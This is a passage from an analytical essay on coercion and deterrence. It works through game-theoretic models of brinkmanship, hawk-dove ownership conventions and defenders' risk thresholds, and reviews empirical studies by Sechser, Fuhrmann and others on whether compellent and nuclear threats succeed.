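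Respondents who read that China was stronger had less faith that it would leave American forces alone after a concession. But they were also more likely to believe its threat, and this effect was about twice as large, so on balance they were less willing to resist. Respondents who read that China had kept its agreement with Vietnam were about 13% less willing to resist, and they found its threat no less believable.

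The experiment supports the idea that people resist when they distrust assurances, but it does not show that a stronger challenger is more likely to fail. Cebul and colleagues suggest that the result might be different if the target already believed the threat, because extra strength would then mainly make the assurance less believable. The respondents were also deciding about remote islands that another country administered, so they had less reason to worry about the next demand than Finns deciding about their own border.

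The argument doesn't depend on human psychology, because the players in Sechser's model are rational and their "fear" is only an estimate of what will happen later. It does require that the challenger might make further demands. A holder has less reason to fear them if the challenger will never be able to threaten it again, or if an outside power can hold the challenger to its promise.

### Ownership as a convention

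Holders might also win because everyone expects them to. The biologist John Maynard Smith wanted to explain why animals that could seriously injure each other often settle disputes without a fight. In his game of hawks and doves, two animals compete for a prize. A hawk fights until one of them is hurt, while a dove makes a display but retreats if the other attacks.

Suppose the prize is worth 2 and an injury is worth −6. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 6, for an average of −2. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the whole prize and the dove gets nothing. When two doves meet, each gets 1 on average.

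Maynard Smith then considered animals that fight like hawks when they own the prize and retreat like doves when they intrude. Each animal is the owner in half its encounters. The table shows what different strategies earn against opponents that follow this ownership rule.

| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership rule | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always hawk | 2 | −2 | 0 |
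| Always dove | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Once the rule is common, an animal that abandons it does worse, so neither hawks nor doves can displace it. Biologists call such a rule an evolutionarily stable strategy. It also spares the animals harmful fights. Without it, a population of hawks and doves settles at one third hawks, and the average payoff is only two thirds.

But the opposite rule, in which every owner retreats and every intruder fights, is just as stable. An animal that follows it earns 0 as owner and 2 as intruder, so it again averages 1. In the same population, a hawk earns −2 as owner and 2 as intruder, for an average of 0, and a dove earns 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. An animal that followed the normal ownership rule would do worst, earning −2 as owner and 1 as intruder, for an average of −0.5.

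The payoffs in this simple model therefore give owners no advantage. Ownership matters only because both animals can see who the owner is and use that to decide who will retreat, as drivers can avoid collisions by all keeping left or all right.

Differences in what the two sides have at stake could help explain why owners usually win in practice. An owner that valued the prize at more than 6 would do better to fight an attacking intruder than to retreat, whatever the convention, so the opposite rule, under which owners give way to intruders, would collapse. A smaller difference would not overturn it. The opposite rule also makes owning things less worthwhile, since the next intruder can take them, but the simple model omits this effect by fixing the value of the prize.

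Both rules may occur in nature. In 1978 the biologist Nicholas Davies reported that male speckled wood butterflies competing for patches of sunlight almost always gave way to the resident, even one that had only just arrived. Later researchers suggested that residents might win because the sun had warmed them, making them better fighters. In 1976 J. Wesley Burgess described a Mexican spider that seems to follow the opposite rule. When a spider that has lost its hiding place enters another spider's, the occupant often leaves and looks for a new one.

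Even a well-established ownership rule does not restrain an intruder that, like a reckless driver who barely minds a crash, has little to lose. If one animal loses only 1 from an injury instead of 6, it gains an average of 0.5 by fighting a hawk and nothing by retreating. Against opponents that follow the ownership rule, it averages 1.25 by always fighting, compared with 1 by also following the rule.

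Animals can follow the ownership rule without human psychology or any understanding of ownership, but the two sides must agree about who the owner is. Davies arranged for pairs of male butterflies to occupy the same patch of sunlight without noticing each other at first. When they met, each behaved like the resident, and their contests lasted much longer than usual.

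## How much risk must a defender accept, and must it add any?

A defender with every reason to resist still has to decide when resisting becomes too dangerous. The driver who has parked across the road does nothing to make a crash more likely, but she will be in the crash if the other car keeps coming. A defender can use simple arithmetic to work out how much danger it should accept before giving way. Whether it should ever add to the danger depends largely on how much the challenger has to lose.

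### The defender's limit

Suppose the defender would lose *V* by yielding and *C* in a catastrophe. The challenger has started something that will end in catastrophe with probability *p* if the defender holds out, but will stop if the defender yields. The defender loses *pC* on average by holding out, so it does better to hold out whenever *p* is below *V*/*C*. If *V* is 10 and *C* is 1,000, the limit is 1%.

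Below that limit, the defender can refuse without adding any risk, but it still bears the risk that the challenger creates, so a challenger can harm a defender that never gives in. At *p* = 0.5%, the defender loses 5 on average by holding out, which is better than losing 10 by giving in but worse than if the challenger had left it alone.

Snyder and Diesing called this limit resolve. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), the political scientist Robert Powell used a more general formula, (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*), where *w* is the gain from prevailing, *s* is the cost of submitting and *d* is the cost of disaster. A defender that prevails only keeps what it already has, so *w* is zero and the formula becomes *s*/*d*, which is *V*/*C*.

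A challenger that would gain 10 by prevailing and lose nothing by backing down has a limit of 10/1,010, or 0.99%. Being the defender therefore makes almost no difference to how much risk a party should run when both sides have the same amount at stake. A defender with a higher limit must have some other reason to resist.

Fear of further demands can be such a reason. If yielding would bring nine more demands of the same size, and the defender would meet them all, the defender would lose 100 by yielding and its limit would rise to 10%. The limit rises only if refusing the first demand prevents the rest. If the challenger would make the other nine demands anyway and create a new risk each time, the defender would have to run the risk ten times to save 100, so its limit for each demand would again be about 1%.

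The limit is also higher if yielding would not remove all the danger. Suppose the challenger cannot fully stop what it has started, and a 2% chance of catastrophe would remain even if the defender yielded. The defender could then accept a risk of nearly 3% from holding out.

Risk accumulates over a long crisis, as it does with Schelling's roulette box, so the limit on acceptable risk applies to all the risk still to come. A defender that accepted a 0.8% risk every day for ten days, always expecting the challenger to give up the next day, would run a total risk of 7.7% for something that justified only 1%.

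### The 99-to-1 case

In Christiano's example, a majority holds 99% of the world, and a minority with 1% threatens to destroy everything unless the majority agrees to an even split. Let *q* be the chance that the minority carries out its threat if the majority refuses. The majority keeps 50% of the world by accepting and an average of 99% × (1 − *q*) by refusing, so it should refuse if *q* is below 49/99, or about 49.5%. This is the same limit as before, with *V* equal to 49 and *C* equal to 99.

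The limit is so high partly because the minority is asking for so much. If the minority created only a 10% risk, the majority would lose 9.9 points on average by refusing, so it would do better to give up any smaller amount. The minority could then ask again, and if it demanded just under a tenth of what the majority had left each time, seven demands would leave the majority with less than half of what it started with. A majority that expected this would have reason to accept more risk at the first demand.

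The limit also depends on treating the end of the world as a loss of 99 points. If the majority thought it was as bad as losing 1,000, the limit would fall to 4.9%.

A minority that values its 1% has no reason to destroy the world after a refusal, because it would lose that share and gain nothing. If it is still free to choose at that point, *q* should be close to zero. The majority needs to worry more if the minority has committed itself, started a process it cannot stop, or cares very little about its own share.

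The minority gains 49 points if the majority accepts its demand, and loses 1 point with probability *q* if the majority refuses. It therefore gains on average by pressing the demand unless it expects a refusal with a probability above 49/(49 + *q*). When *q* is one half, that threshold is about 99%, so a majority that refused 19 times out of 20 would not deter it.

The minority may also have some reason to doubt that the majority will refuse. At *q* = 50%, the majority would keep 50 points by accepting and 49.5 on average by refusing, so a majority that compared only these payoffs would accept.

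### An opponent with nothing to lose

More generally, suppose a challenger gains *G* if the defender yields and loses *L* in a catastrophe. It will press its demand unless it thinks the probability of a refusal is above *G*/(*G* + *qL*). The table shows how this threshold changes with *L* when *G* is 49. The last column shows what happens if the defender doubles the risk, so that a refusal is certain to end in catastrophe.

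| Challenger's loss in a catastrophe | Chance of refusal needed to deter it, *q* = 50% | Chance of refusal needed to deter it, *q* = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 32.9% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 83.1% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the risk makes a large difference against a challenger that would lose 100, but hardly any against one that would lose 1. Adding risk therefore helps a defender least against the most reckless opponents.

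When *L* is zero, adding risk achieves nothing, because the challenger is indifferent between pressing and doing nothing even if the defender is certain to refuse. If the challenger would prefer a catastrophe to its present position, it will press even when it knows that the defender will refuse.

In Powell's formula, resolve reaches 100% when disaster would be no worse for a state than submitting. Dixit and colleagues use the same condition in their model of the Cuban missile crisis, where a player who would find catastrophe less bad than losing never concedes. Powell called such states "undeterable" but saw little evidence that any existed. He thought it was more accurate to describe a rogue state as one that would run a greater risk than other states.

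Threats of shared ruin do not deter an opponent that is truly indifferent to it. The defender has to rely on denial or threaten something else the opponent values. For example, if the minority would also lose something it values at 49 points when its attempt failed, a 50% chance of refusal would be enough to deter it, even if it did not mind the end of the world at all.

Schelling observed in 1960 that threats often cannot control madmen or small children. He also thought that an enemy must have some tolerable alternative, or it might react like a trapped lion. A defender can provide one by giving the challenger more to lose. Suppose the majority raised the minority's share from 1% to 10%, and the minority then threatened to destroy the world unless it got half. The chance of refusal needed to deter the minority would fall only from 99% to 89%, a small improvement for giving up nine percentage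 points. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely.

Denial can help by making a catastrophe less damaging to the defender. In his 2003 article, Powell modelled a missile defence that reduces the damage from a nuclear attack by a fraction *e*, from *C* to (1 − *e*)*C*. A 90% effective defence would raise the defender's limit from 1% to 10%.

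Powell found that the missile defence would also encourage the United States to take more risks in a confrontation with a small nuclear state. The country would get more of what it wanted, but unless the defence was extremely effective, the chance of a nuclear weapon striking the United States would probably rise. Missile defence has this effect because it limits the damage from an attack without making the attack harder to launch. Denial that stopped the challenger from creating the risk would not have this drawback.

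### Who escalates in models of brinkmanship

So far, the defender has faced a known risk and only had to decide whether to accept it. In models of brinkmanship, both sides decide how long to hold out, usually without knowing how much risk the other will accept.

In Powell's 2003 model, the risk of disaster grows as long as the crisis lasts. He compared this to an auction in which the two sides bid with risk instead of money. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run as much risk as the lower bidder was willing to accept.

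If both sides know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis, because the less resolute side knows it cannot win and gives way at once rather than run a risk. Crises happen only when each side thinks the other might give way first. The danger is greatest when neither has a clear advantage.

Even then, a state should stop well short of its resolve, the largest risk it would run for a certain victory. In Powell's example, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. Holding out longer would make victory more likely but not certain, and the extra danger would soon outweigh the gain.

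*Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (Nalebuff, 1986) found that, in its model, a state that seeks an advantage by making the crisis more dangerous more quickly does not change the total risk that the two sides run. Powell explains that both sides respond to a steeper rise in danger by giving up sooner, which shortens the crisis.

In Dixit and colleagues' model, the risk of catastrophe rises each day for thirteen days, and neither side can change it except by conceding. Winning has a payoff of 1 and losing has a payoff of −1. Each side's payoff from a catastrophe is between −10 and 0, and the other side doesn't know it. Dixit and colleagues guessed that the daily risk began at 1% and reached 100% on the last day, which gave a cumulative chance of disaster of nearly 60%. Their inputs were rough, but the model shows how a crisis can become extremely dangerous even if neither side deliberately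 adds any risk.

The model also shows why a defender should not grow more confident as a crisis drags on. The longer the opponent holds out, the more likely it is that the opponent isn't bluffing. At the start, 10% of players are so hard-line that they will never concede. By the last two days, every player who would lose more than 1.8 in a catastrophe has given up, and about 56% of those who remain (1 in 1.8) will never concede.

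Theorists have reached different conclusions about whether greater resolve helps a state. In Powell's 1988 model, the more resolute state may lose, and greater resolve can reduce a state's chance of prevailing and leave it worse off on average. In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* (2024), Kenkel and Schram studied a class of models they call contests of nerves, in which resolve does not affect how easily a defender can create risk. They proved that in every equilibrium of these models, more resolute defenders face at least as high a chance of war as less resolute ones and do at least as well on average.

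Part of the difference may come from how Kenkel and Schram and Powell define resolve. Kenkel and Schram measure it only by how well a defender would do in a war, while Powell's 1988 measure also includes what the defender would get by winning or giving way. Kenkel and Schram report that their result holds in every model with probabilistic escalation in Powell's 1990 book on nuclear deterrence.

Powell later added military strength to his theory, in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). In this model, a challenger can use more force, but doing so also raises the risk of nuclear escalation. The more likely the defender is to have greater resolve, the less force the challenger uses. A defender's resolve can therefore limit how much force a challenger uses, even when it doesn't prevent the challenge.

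Defenders also have reason to be wary of making every clash more dangerous. In the model, when using more force raises the nuclear risk more steeply, highly violent conflict becomes less likely, but less violent conflict becomes more likely.

### The case for matching

Matching means answering the challenger's risk by adding more. An example from Kenkel and Schram shows why a defender might want to commit to this. A defender holds a prize worth 1, and a challenger may try to take it. If challenged, the defender can respond cautiously, with a 5% risk of war, and keep 40% of the prize if war is avoided. Or it can respond boldly, with a 20% risk, and keep 75%. War is worth −2 to the defender and −1 to the challenger.

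The defender gets 0.28 on average from the cautious response and 0.20 from the bold one, so once challenged, it will choose caution. The challenger then gets 0.52 on average. A bold response would leave the challenger with an average of zero, the same as if it had done nothing. If the challenger knew that the defender's response would be even slightly more dangerous than the bold one, it would not challenge, and the defender would keep the whole prize without any risk of war.

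This is probably the best argument for matching, but it depends on the challenger finding war worse than leaving the prize alone. Suppose the challenger is indifferent between the two, so that war is worth 0 to it instead of −1. It then gets 0.20 on average from a challenge even if the response is bold, so it goes ahead. By committing itself, the defender has reduced its own payoff from 0.28 to 0.20 and made war four times as likely.

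Another argument for matching is that a defender with a known limit is easy to exploit. If a challenger knows that the defender will give way at a 1% risk, it can create a 2% risk and expect to win. A reckless challenger would hardly mind the extra risk. A commitment to match might remove this temptation.

A commitment to refuse could do the same with less danger. A challenger that is certain the defender will refuse has nothing to gain from creating the risk, whether or not the defender adds to it. Either commitment would be painful to keep, but matching would be worse. With *V* = 10 and *C* = 1,000, the defender's expected loss is 20 if it refuses at a 2% risk and about 40 if it matches with another 2%. The challenger therefore has more reason to believe a commitment to refuse.

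Matching can still help when the challenger has a lot to lose and doubts that the defender will refuse. In the table, when the challenger would lose 100, doubling the risk lowers the required chance of refusal from about one half to one third. But the defender must be able to bear the additional risk, and the challenger must have time to back down.

Adding risk can also make a defender less willing to fight. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) models a defender that builds up conventional forces to deter an attack. The defender must be strong enough to be willing to fight and to make fighting unattractive to the challenger. A greater risk of accidental nuclear war makes the challenger easier to deter, but it also means the defender needs more strength before it is willing to fight.

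The effect depends on how much the two sides value the prize. In Schram's model, *v* is the value of the prize, *c* is the rate at which fighting imposes costs, and *r* is the expected rate of harm from nuclear escalation. For simplicity, suppose all three are the same for both sides and α, a scaling factor, is 1. The defender then needs at least a 1 − *v*/(*c* + *r*) chance of winning a conventional war to be willing to fight, and at least a *v*/(*c* + *r*) chance to deter the challenger. Suppose also that *c* is 20.

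- If the prize is worth 15, the defender needs a 75% chance of winning to deter the challenger when there is no nuclear risk. Raising *r* to 5 lowers this to 60%, because the challenger now has more to fear from a war.
- If the prize is worth only 5, the defender again needs a 75% chance when there is no nuclear risk, but this time to make itself willing to fight. Raising *r* to 5 increases the figure to 80%.

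If the challenger does not mind nuclear war, the extra risk no longer helps, even when the prize is worth 15. The defender still needs a 75% chance of winning to deter the challenger, and the extra risk makes any war more dangerous for the defender.

### Showing resolve in other ways

A defender may still want to add risk to show that it is resolute. In Powell's 2003 model, a state does better when its opponent thinks it is more resolute. Running a risk can be convincing because a less resolute state would be reluctant to do the same.

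A state can also show resolve by paying for military preparations. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev argues that moves such as mobilising troops are more believable because they are costly, and that they also improve a state's chances in a war. In his models, powerful states can use such moves to get better peaceful outcomes while lowering the risk of war. Schram likewise finds that signalling resolve with conventional forces can lead to fewer conflicts and less nuclear risk than signalling it with nuclear risk.

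Slantchev warns that military preparations are expensive and that a state may need far more force than the issue seems to justify. If leaders decide that coercing an opponent would cost too much, they may choose to fight instead.

A resolute defender that can act effectively at low levels of conflict can also end up running less risk of war than an irresolute one. In an example from Kenkel and Schram, the resolute defender has a fairly safe response that takes few resources, while every response takes a lot of resources for the irresolute defender. The resolute defender chooses a response with a 5% risk of war, and the irresolute one chooses a response with a 20% risk. An observer who treated risk-taking as a sign of resolve would mistake the irresolute defender for the resolute one.

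Capabilities like these matter because challengers do not always rely on the fear of shared disaster. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that to coerce a nuclear-armed opponent with conventional threats, a challenger needs a limited military option that can succeed without escalating the conflict further than the challenger wants. A defender that can defeat such an operation can counter the threat even if the challenger cares little about the risk of nuclear war.

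## How often do compellent threats succeed?

If holders tend to resist harder than challengers press, compellent threats should often fail. For decades this was difficult to check, because the two datasets that scholars mostly used to study disputes between states do not separate compellence from deterrence. Sechser built a dataset of only compellent threats, described in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. It covers 210 threats, about 2.5 a year. In 87 of them, or 41%, the target did essentially everything the challenger demanded.

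Compellence is therefore far from hopeless, but the figure depends on which threats Sechser counted and what he accepted as success.

### What counts as a threat and as success

In the dataset, a compellent threat is an explicit demand by one state that another change the status quo in some material way, backed by a threat of military force. The challenger can make the threat in words or by moving troops. Robert Kennedy's warning to the Soviet ambassador during the Cuban missile crisis counts, even though he was the attorney general, because the Soviets believed he spoke for the president.

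Sechser does not count a demand to drop a plan as a compellent threat. In 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to send troops into North Korea. Some scholars call this warning compellence, since the US government had already approved the move, but Sechser left it out because the troops had not yet crossed the border.

He also left out threats between states already at war and threats against rebels or terrorists. If a state seized land and then told the owner to accept the loss, he treated the warning as deterrence, because the owner could comply by doing nothing. He included bluffs, as well as demands that the challenger hoped the target would reject, because a target often cannot tell at the time whether a demand is sincere.

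Success means that the target complied, which is different from the challenger getting what it wanted. The American demand in 1990 that Iraq leave Kuwait counts as a failure, even though the United States and its allies drove the Iraqis out the following year. The American demand in 1979 that Iran release the embassy hostages also counts as a failure, because the threat of force had faded by the time Iran released them in 1981. Partial compliance is also a failure, such as when a challenger demands a province and receives half of it.

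Sechser's 41% includes some cases in which the target gave way only after the challenger used force. In later work with the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, he also required the challenger to get its way without using force, which lowers the success rate to about 30%. In 1968, for example, the Soviet Union demanded that Czechoslovakia reverse its political reforms, and Czechoslovakia complied after minor fighting, so the threat counts as a success under the original test but not under the stricter one.

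Half the challengers that mobilised troops or made some other show of force succeeded by the original test, compared with one in eight of those that did not. This fits Slantchev's argument that costly military moves make a threat more believable. It is harder to explain why challengers that outspent the target on armed forces succeeded 36% of the time, while those that spent less succeeded 60% of the time.

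### Whether nuclear weapons help

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, used the dataset to show that nuclear-armed challengers were no more likely to succeed than others. If challengers failed mainly because they could not threaten enough harm, those with nuclear weapons should have succeeded more often. The rates below come from a fuller account in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. They use the stricter test and count each challenger in a joint threat separately, which makes 242 cases.

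| Challenger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Had no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 16% |
| All cases without such a monopoly | 33% |

The 20% represents ten successes in about 50 attempts, and the ten come from only seven crises. France, Britain and the United States, for example, are each credited with a success for making the Bosnian Serbs withdraw their heavy artillery from around Sarajevo in 1994. Six of the failures are demands by South Africa in the 1980s that its neighbours stop supporting the African National Congress, which was fighting white rule. South Africa did not admit to having nuclear weapons until 1993, so its arsenal can hardly have added much to these threats. However, leaving these six out raises the success rate only to 22%.

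After allowing for other differences between the cases, such as conventional strength and the kind of issue in dispute, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated that having nuclear weapons lowered a challenger's chance of success from 41% to 29%. A difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance, so it does not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. They also found no advantage from nuclear weapons when they measured the size of the arsenals and the gap between them, or when they counted threats as successful if the target met only some of the demands.

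In their explanation, a compellent threat works best when the challenger could seize what it wants by force and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. They cannot rescue hostages or occupy a city, and using them on disputed territory might ruin it. A government that used them to win such a dispute would also face sanctions and hostile alliances, and would encourage other states to build nuclear weapons. Few demands are important enough to justify these consequences. In 2001 the Afghan government refused to hand over Osama bin Laden, even though the United States wanted him badly and Afghanistan had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack would not have helped find him.

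Brinkmanship is supposed to overcome this problem, but challengers have seldom tried it. Nuclear-armed challengers made shows of force in 78% of cases, hardly more than the 74% for other challengers. Among the 41 failures, Sechser and Fuhrmann found significant nuclear brinkmanship in only two crises, between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 2001 and 2002. They concluded that leaders dislike giving up control of events and will rarely do so to get a demand met.

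This leaves open how well nuclear threats would work if states made them more often. In *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), which discusses the book and its critics, Trager remarks that when a traffic officer directs cars, the gun in her holster probably makes no difference. Most threats in the dataset are similar, in that nobody mentioned nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that many theorists expected nuclear weapons to help even when nobody mentioned them, and their data do count against that view.

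### Studies that found an advantage

Other researchers have found that nuclear weapons do help states prevail in crises. In *Winning with the Bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined international crises from 1945 to 2000. Nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail against non-nuclear states, and could expect those crises to be much shorter than crises between two non-nuclear states.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, looked at 52 pairs of nuclear-armed states in 20 crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He argues that this state expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and is therefore willing to accept more risk.

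Both studies used the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which records who won each crisis. But a state can win a crisis without compelling anyone. The dataset counts the Gulf War of 1991 as an American victory, although Iraq had rejected the American ultimatum. In 1964 American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The dataset lists this as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, even though neither had threatened the other. *Standoffs* cites an analysis that found no coercive threat in about 85% of the dataset's observations.

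A state can also win by deterring its opponent. The Soviet Union tried to push the Western powers out of Berlin in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the United States had the larger arsenal, but they stayed. The outcome fits Kroenig's theory, but Perkovich (2017), reviewing Sechser and Fuhrmann's book in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, reports their view that the nuclear balance did not decide it. They think the United States prevailed because it was defending the status quo and the Soviet Union was trying to change it.

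If nuclear weapons helped only defenders, nuclear-armed states would still win more crises, but their compellent threats would succeed no more often than other states' threats. Some separate evidence suggests that nuclear weapons do help defenders. A companion study, *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009), found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence. The protection is not complete, since Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 even though it had nuclear weapons.

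In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) object mainly that the case for larger arsenals fails to separate deterrence from compellence. They argue that its supporters expect weapons suited to preventing a catastrophe to be useful for extracting concessions too.

The two sets of findings may also apply to different situations. The American think tank CNAS (2014) suggested that nuclear weapons could be poor tools of coercion in general, while a larger arsenal still matters in a crisis between two nuclear powers, where the danger of nuclear war is greater. Most of the nuclear-armed challengers in Sechser's dataset faced targets without nuclear weapons, so his data provide little evidence about crises between nuclear powers.

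In a blog post, Kroenig (2013) blamed the disagreement on Sechser's coding of the cases, which he concluded must have favoured weak states. He found it bizarre that nuclear weapons reduced a challenger's chance of success by a statistically significant amount in 10 of the 29 relevant models in the appendix to the 2013 article, and that greater conventional strength also seemed to be a handicap in several models.

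### Why strong challengers might fail as often as weak ones

The results are less bizarre if strong and weak states make different demands. States consider their own strength in choosing when to make a threat and how much to ask for, so the threats we observe are not a random sample of possible threats. The distortion this causes is called a selection effect.

Suppose a territory is worth 100 to both sides, and a strong challenger would win a war 70% of the time. War would cost the challenger 4. It would cost half of all targets 4 and the other half 20, and the challenger cannot tell which kind it faces. A target for whom war costs 4 would keep 30 − 4 = 26 on average if it refused and fought, so it will give up as much as 74 to avoid a war. A target for whom war costs 20 will give up as much as 90.

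The challenger can demand 74 and be sure of getting it, or demand 90 with an even chance of getting it. If the target refuses, war leaves the challenger with 70 − 4 = 66 on average. Demanding 90 yields (90 + 66)/2 = 78 on average, more than 74, so the challenger makes the larger demand and half its threats fail.

A weak challenger that would win only 30% of the time can demand 34 and be sure of getting it, or demand 50 and have an even chance. The larger demand is worth (50 + 26)/2 = 38 on average, so the weak challenger also takes the gamble, and half its threats fail too. The strong challenger's threats succeed no more often, but it gains 40 points more on average.

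Weak challengers may even succeed more often than strong ones. If war would cost the weak challenger 20 instead of 4, demanding 50 would be worth only (50 + 10)/2 = 30, so it would demand 34 instead and always get it. It would succeed twice as often as the strong challenger, but for less than half the gain. A weak state that cannot risk a war might also make no threat unless it was confident that the target would give way. Either kind of caution could help explain why challengers with smaller military budgets did better in Sechser's data, alongside his own explanation that targets fear further demands from the strong.

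In the roundtable, Beardsley raised the problem of growing demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that nuclear-armed states do not seem to demand more than other states. Only 51% of nuclear-armed states' demands concerned territory or the removal of leaders, which are usually the most serious issues, compared with 72% of demands by states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states also had no advantage when Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at serious and less serious issues separately.

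These checks are reassuring but crude. China's 1965 demand that India withdraw from some outposts in Kashmir was about territory, and so is a demand for a whole province. Both challengers in the example above make territorial demands, so a researcher who recorded only the type of issue would miss that one was asking for nearly twice as much as the other.

Nuclear-armed states might also win concessions without threatening anyone. To test this, Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, including those in which neither side had made a threat. Perkovich reports that states with nuclear weapons won concessions 35% of the time and states without them 36% of the time. Sechser and Fuhrmann also found no sign of an advantage in disputes where one side acquired nuclear weapons partway through. Those disputes were already on record, so any later concessions would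 have been visible.

This is their best answer to the charge that the threat data hide nuclear successes, but it still does not measure how much each side gave up. Beardsley also objected that states choose whether to build nuclear weapons. If ambitious states, or states that had struggled to coerce others, were more likely to build them, their low success rate might reflect those traits. Sechser and Fuhrmann thought fear of other states' nuclear threats was a more common motive, as it was for China, but agreed that the question needed more research.

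Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that most studies on both sides of the debate have neglected this kind of strategic selection, and that both sides have therefore drawn unjustified conclusions. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that results also conflict because nuclear crises work in different ways, so a researcher's findings depend on which crises are in the sample.

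### Comparing compellence with deterrence

None of these studies compares compellence with deterrence directly. The obvious way to compare them is to set Sechser's success rate beside one for deterrent threats. In 1984, the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett began publishing statistical work on extended deterrence, in which a state threatens to fight for an ally or some other third party. Sechser cites a 1988 study by Huth in which such threats succeeded about 59% of the time, and a 2002 study by Vesna Danilovic in which they succeeded 50% of the time among great powers.

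Both figures are higher than Sechser's 41%, as Schelling would have expected. But the gap ranges from 9 percentage points, between Danilovic's figure and Sechser's original test, to about 29, between Huth's figure and the stricter test. Sechser called the comparison tentative.

Walter Petersen collected cases of both deterrent and compellent threats, and reported in 1986 that deterrent threats were more likely to succeed. But he assumed that every war between states began with a failed compellent threat, which makes compellence look less effective than it is. For example, he counted the surprise attack on Israel in 1973 as a failure of compellence, even though Egypt and Syria had made no demand before it.

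Studies of deterrence have the opposite problem, because it is hard to know whether the threat made any difference. If a state makes a threat and its opponent doesn't attack, the opponent may have changed its mind or may never have meant to attack. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued in 1989 that in many of the successes in Huth and Russett's data, the opponent had never meant to attack, which would make the success rate too high. They also thought that many of the threats could equally count as compellence, depending on which side's view of the status quo one adopted. It is easier to tell whether a compellent threat made a difference, since a target is unlikely to give up what the challenger demands without one.

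Other features of the deterrence studies probably make their success rates understate how often defenders of the status quo succeed. The studies covered only extended deterrence, in which a state threatens to defend another country, and such threats are less credible than threats to defend its own territory. They also covered only crises, when an attack already seemed possible, and so left out the opponents who were deterred most easily and never started one.

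Suppose 100 states each want to seize something from a neighbour. Eighty never try, because they expect the neighbour to fight. The other 20 gather troops at the border, their neighbours threaten war, and ten of the 20 back down. Deterrence has worked in 90 of the 100 cases, but a researcher who counts only the open threats will report a success rate of 50%.

James Fearon concluded from this kind of selection that, once a crisis has begun, deterrence may be *more* likely to fail if the defender has a formal alliance with the threatened state. The alliance was public, so it had already deterred the less determined challengers, leaving only the determined ones to start a crisis.

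Compellence also has hidden cases. Suppose challengers wanted their targets to give up 100 things. They made open threats over 50 and succeeded in 20 cases, so the published success rate is 40%, whatever happened with the other 50. If challengers stayed silent about those because they expected a refusal, they got what they wanted only 20 times out of 100. If the targets gave them up at the first hint of displeasure, challengers got what they wanted 70 times.

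Sechser thought that hidden threats were a more serious problem for studies of deterrence than for studies of compellence. Everyone knows without being told that a state will probably fight if invaded, but a specific demand is hard to convey without stating it. If he is right, the record leaves out more successes of deterrence than of compellence, and the true gap between the two could be wider than the published one. But nobody can count these successes, because most neighbours leave each other alone and some would do so without being deterred.

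The gap between the published rates is therefore only weak evidence that holders have an advantage, and it does not show how large any advantage is. The compellence rates are more useful on their own. Three or four compellent threats in ten succeed, so a defender cannot assume that a challenger's threat will fail, but it also need not assume that a challenger with far more destructive weapons will win.

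That second conclusion may not hold against a reckless challenger. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear-armed challengers fail largely because using the weapons would damage their own interests too much. In the roundtable, Nina Tannenwald, a scholar of the taboo against nuclear weapons, inferred from their argument that nuclear coercion could succeed only if the challenger were weak in conventional forces, had a great deal at stake and were indifferent to consequences of every kind. Few of the governments in the dataset came close to that description.

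## What happened when states used nuclear threats to demand a change?

A nuclear-armed state can make demands without mentioning its nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser found that only six of the 50 compellent threats by such states in Sechser's dataset came with a nuclear threat. They therefore drew up their own list of nuclear compellent threats, meaning demands for a change in the status quo backed by an explicit or implicit threat to use nuclear weapons. In their 2024 working paper, they list ten since 1945 and judge that three plausibly succeeded.

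| Year | Threat | Demand | How the threat arose | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States to Japan | Surrender | Surprise | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union to Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | Surprise | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union to the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Known risk | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union to the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Known risk | No |
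| 1962 | United States to the Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Both | Yes |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union to China | Resume border talks | Known risk | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union to China | Resume border talks | Known risk | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States to the Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Known risk | No |
| 1973 | United States to Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Surprise | No |
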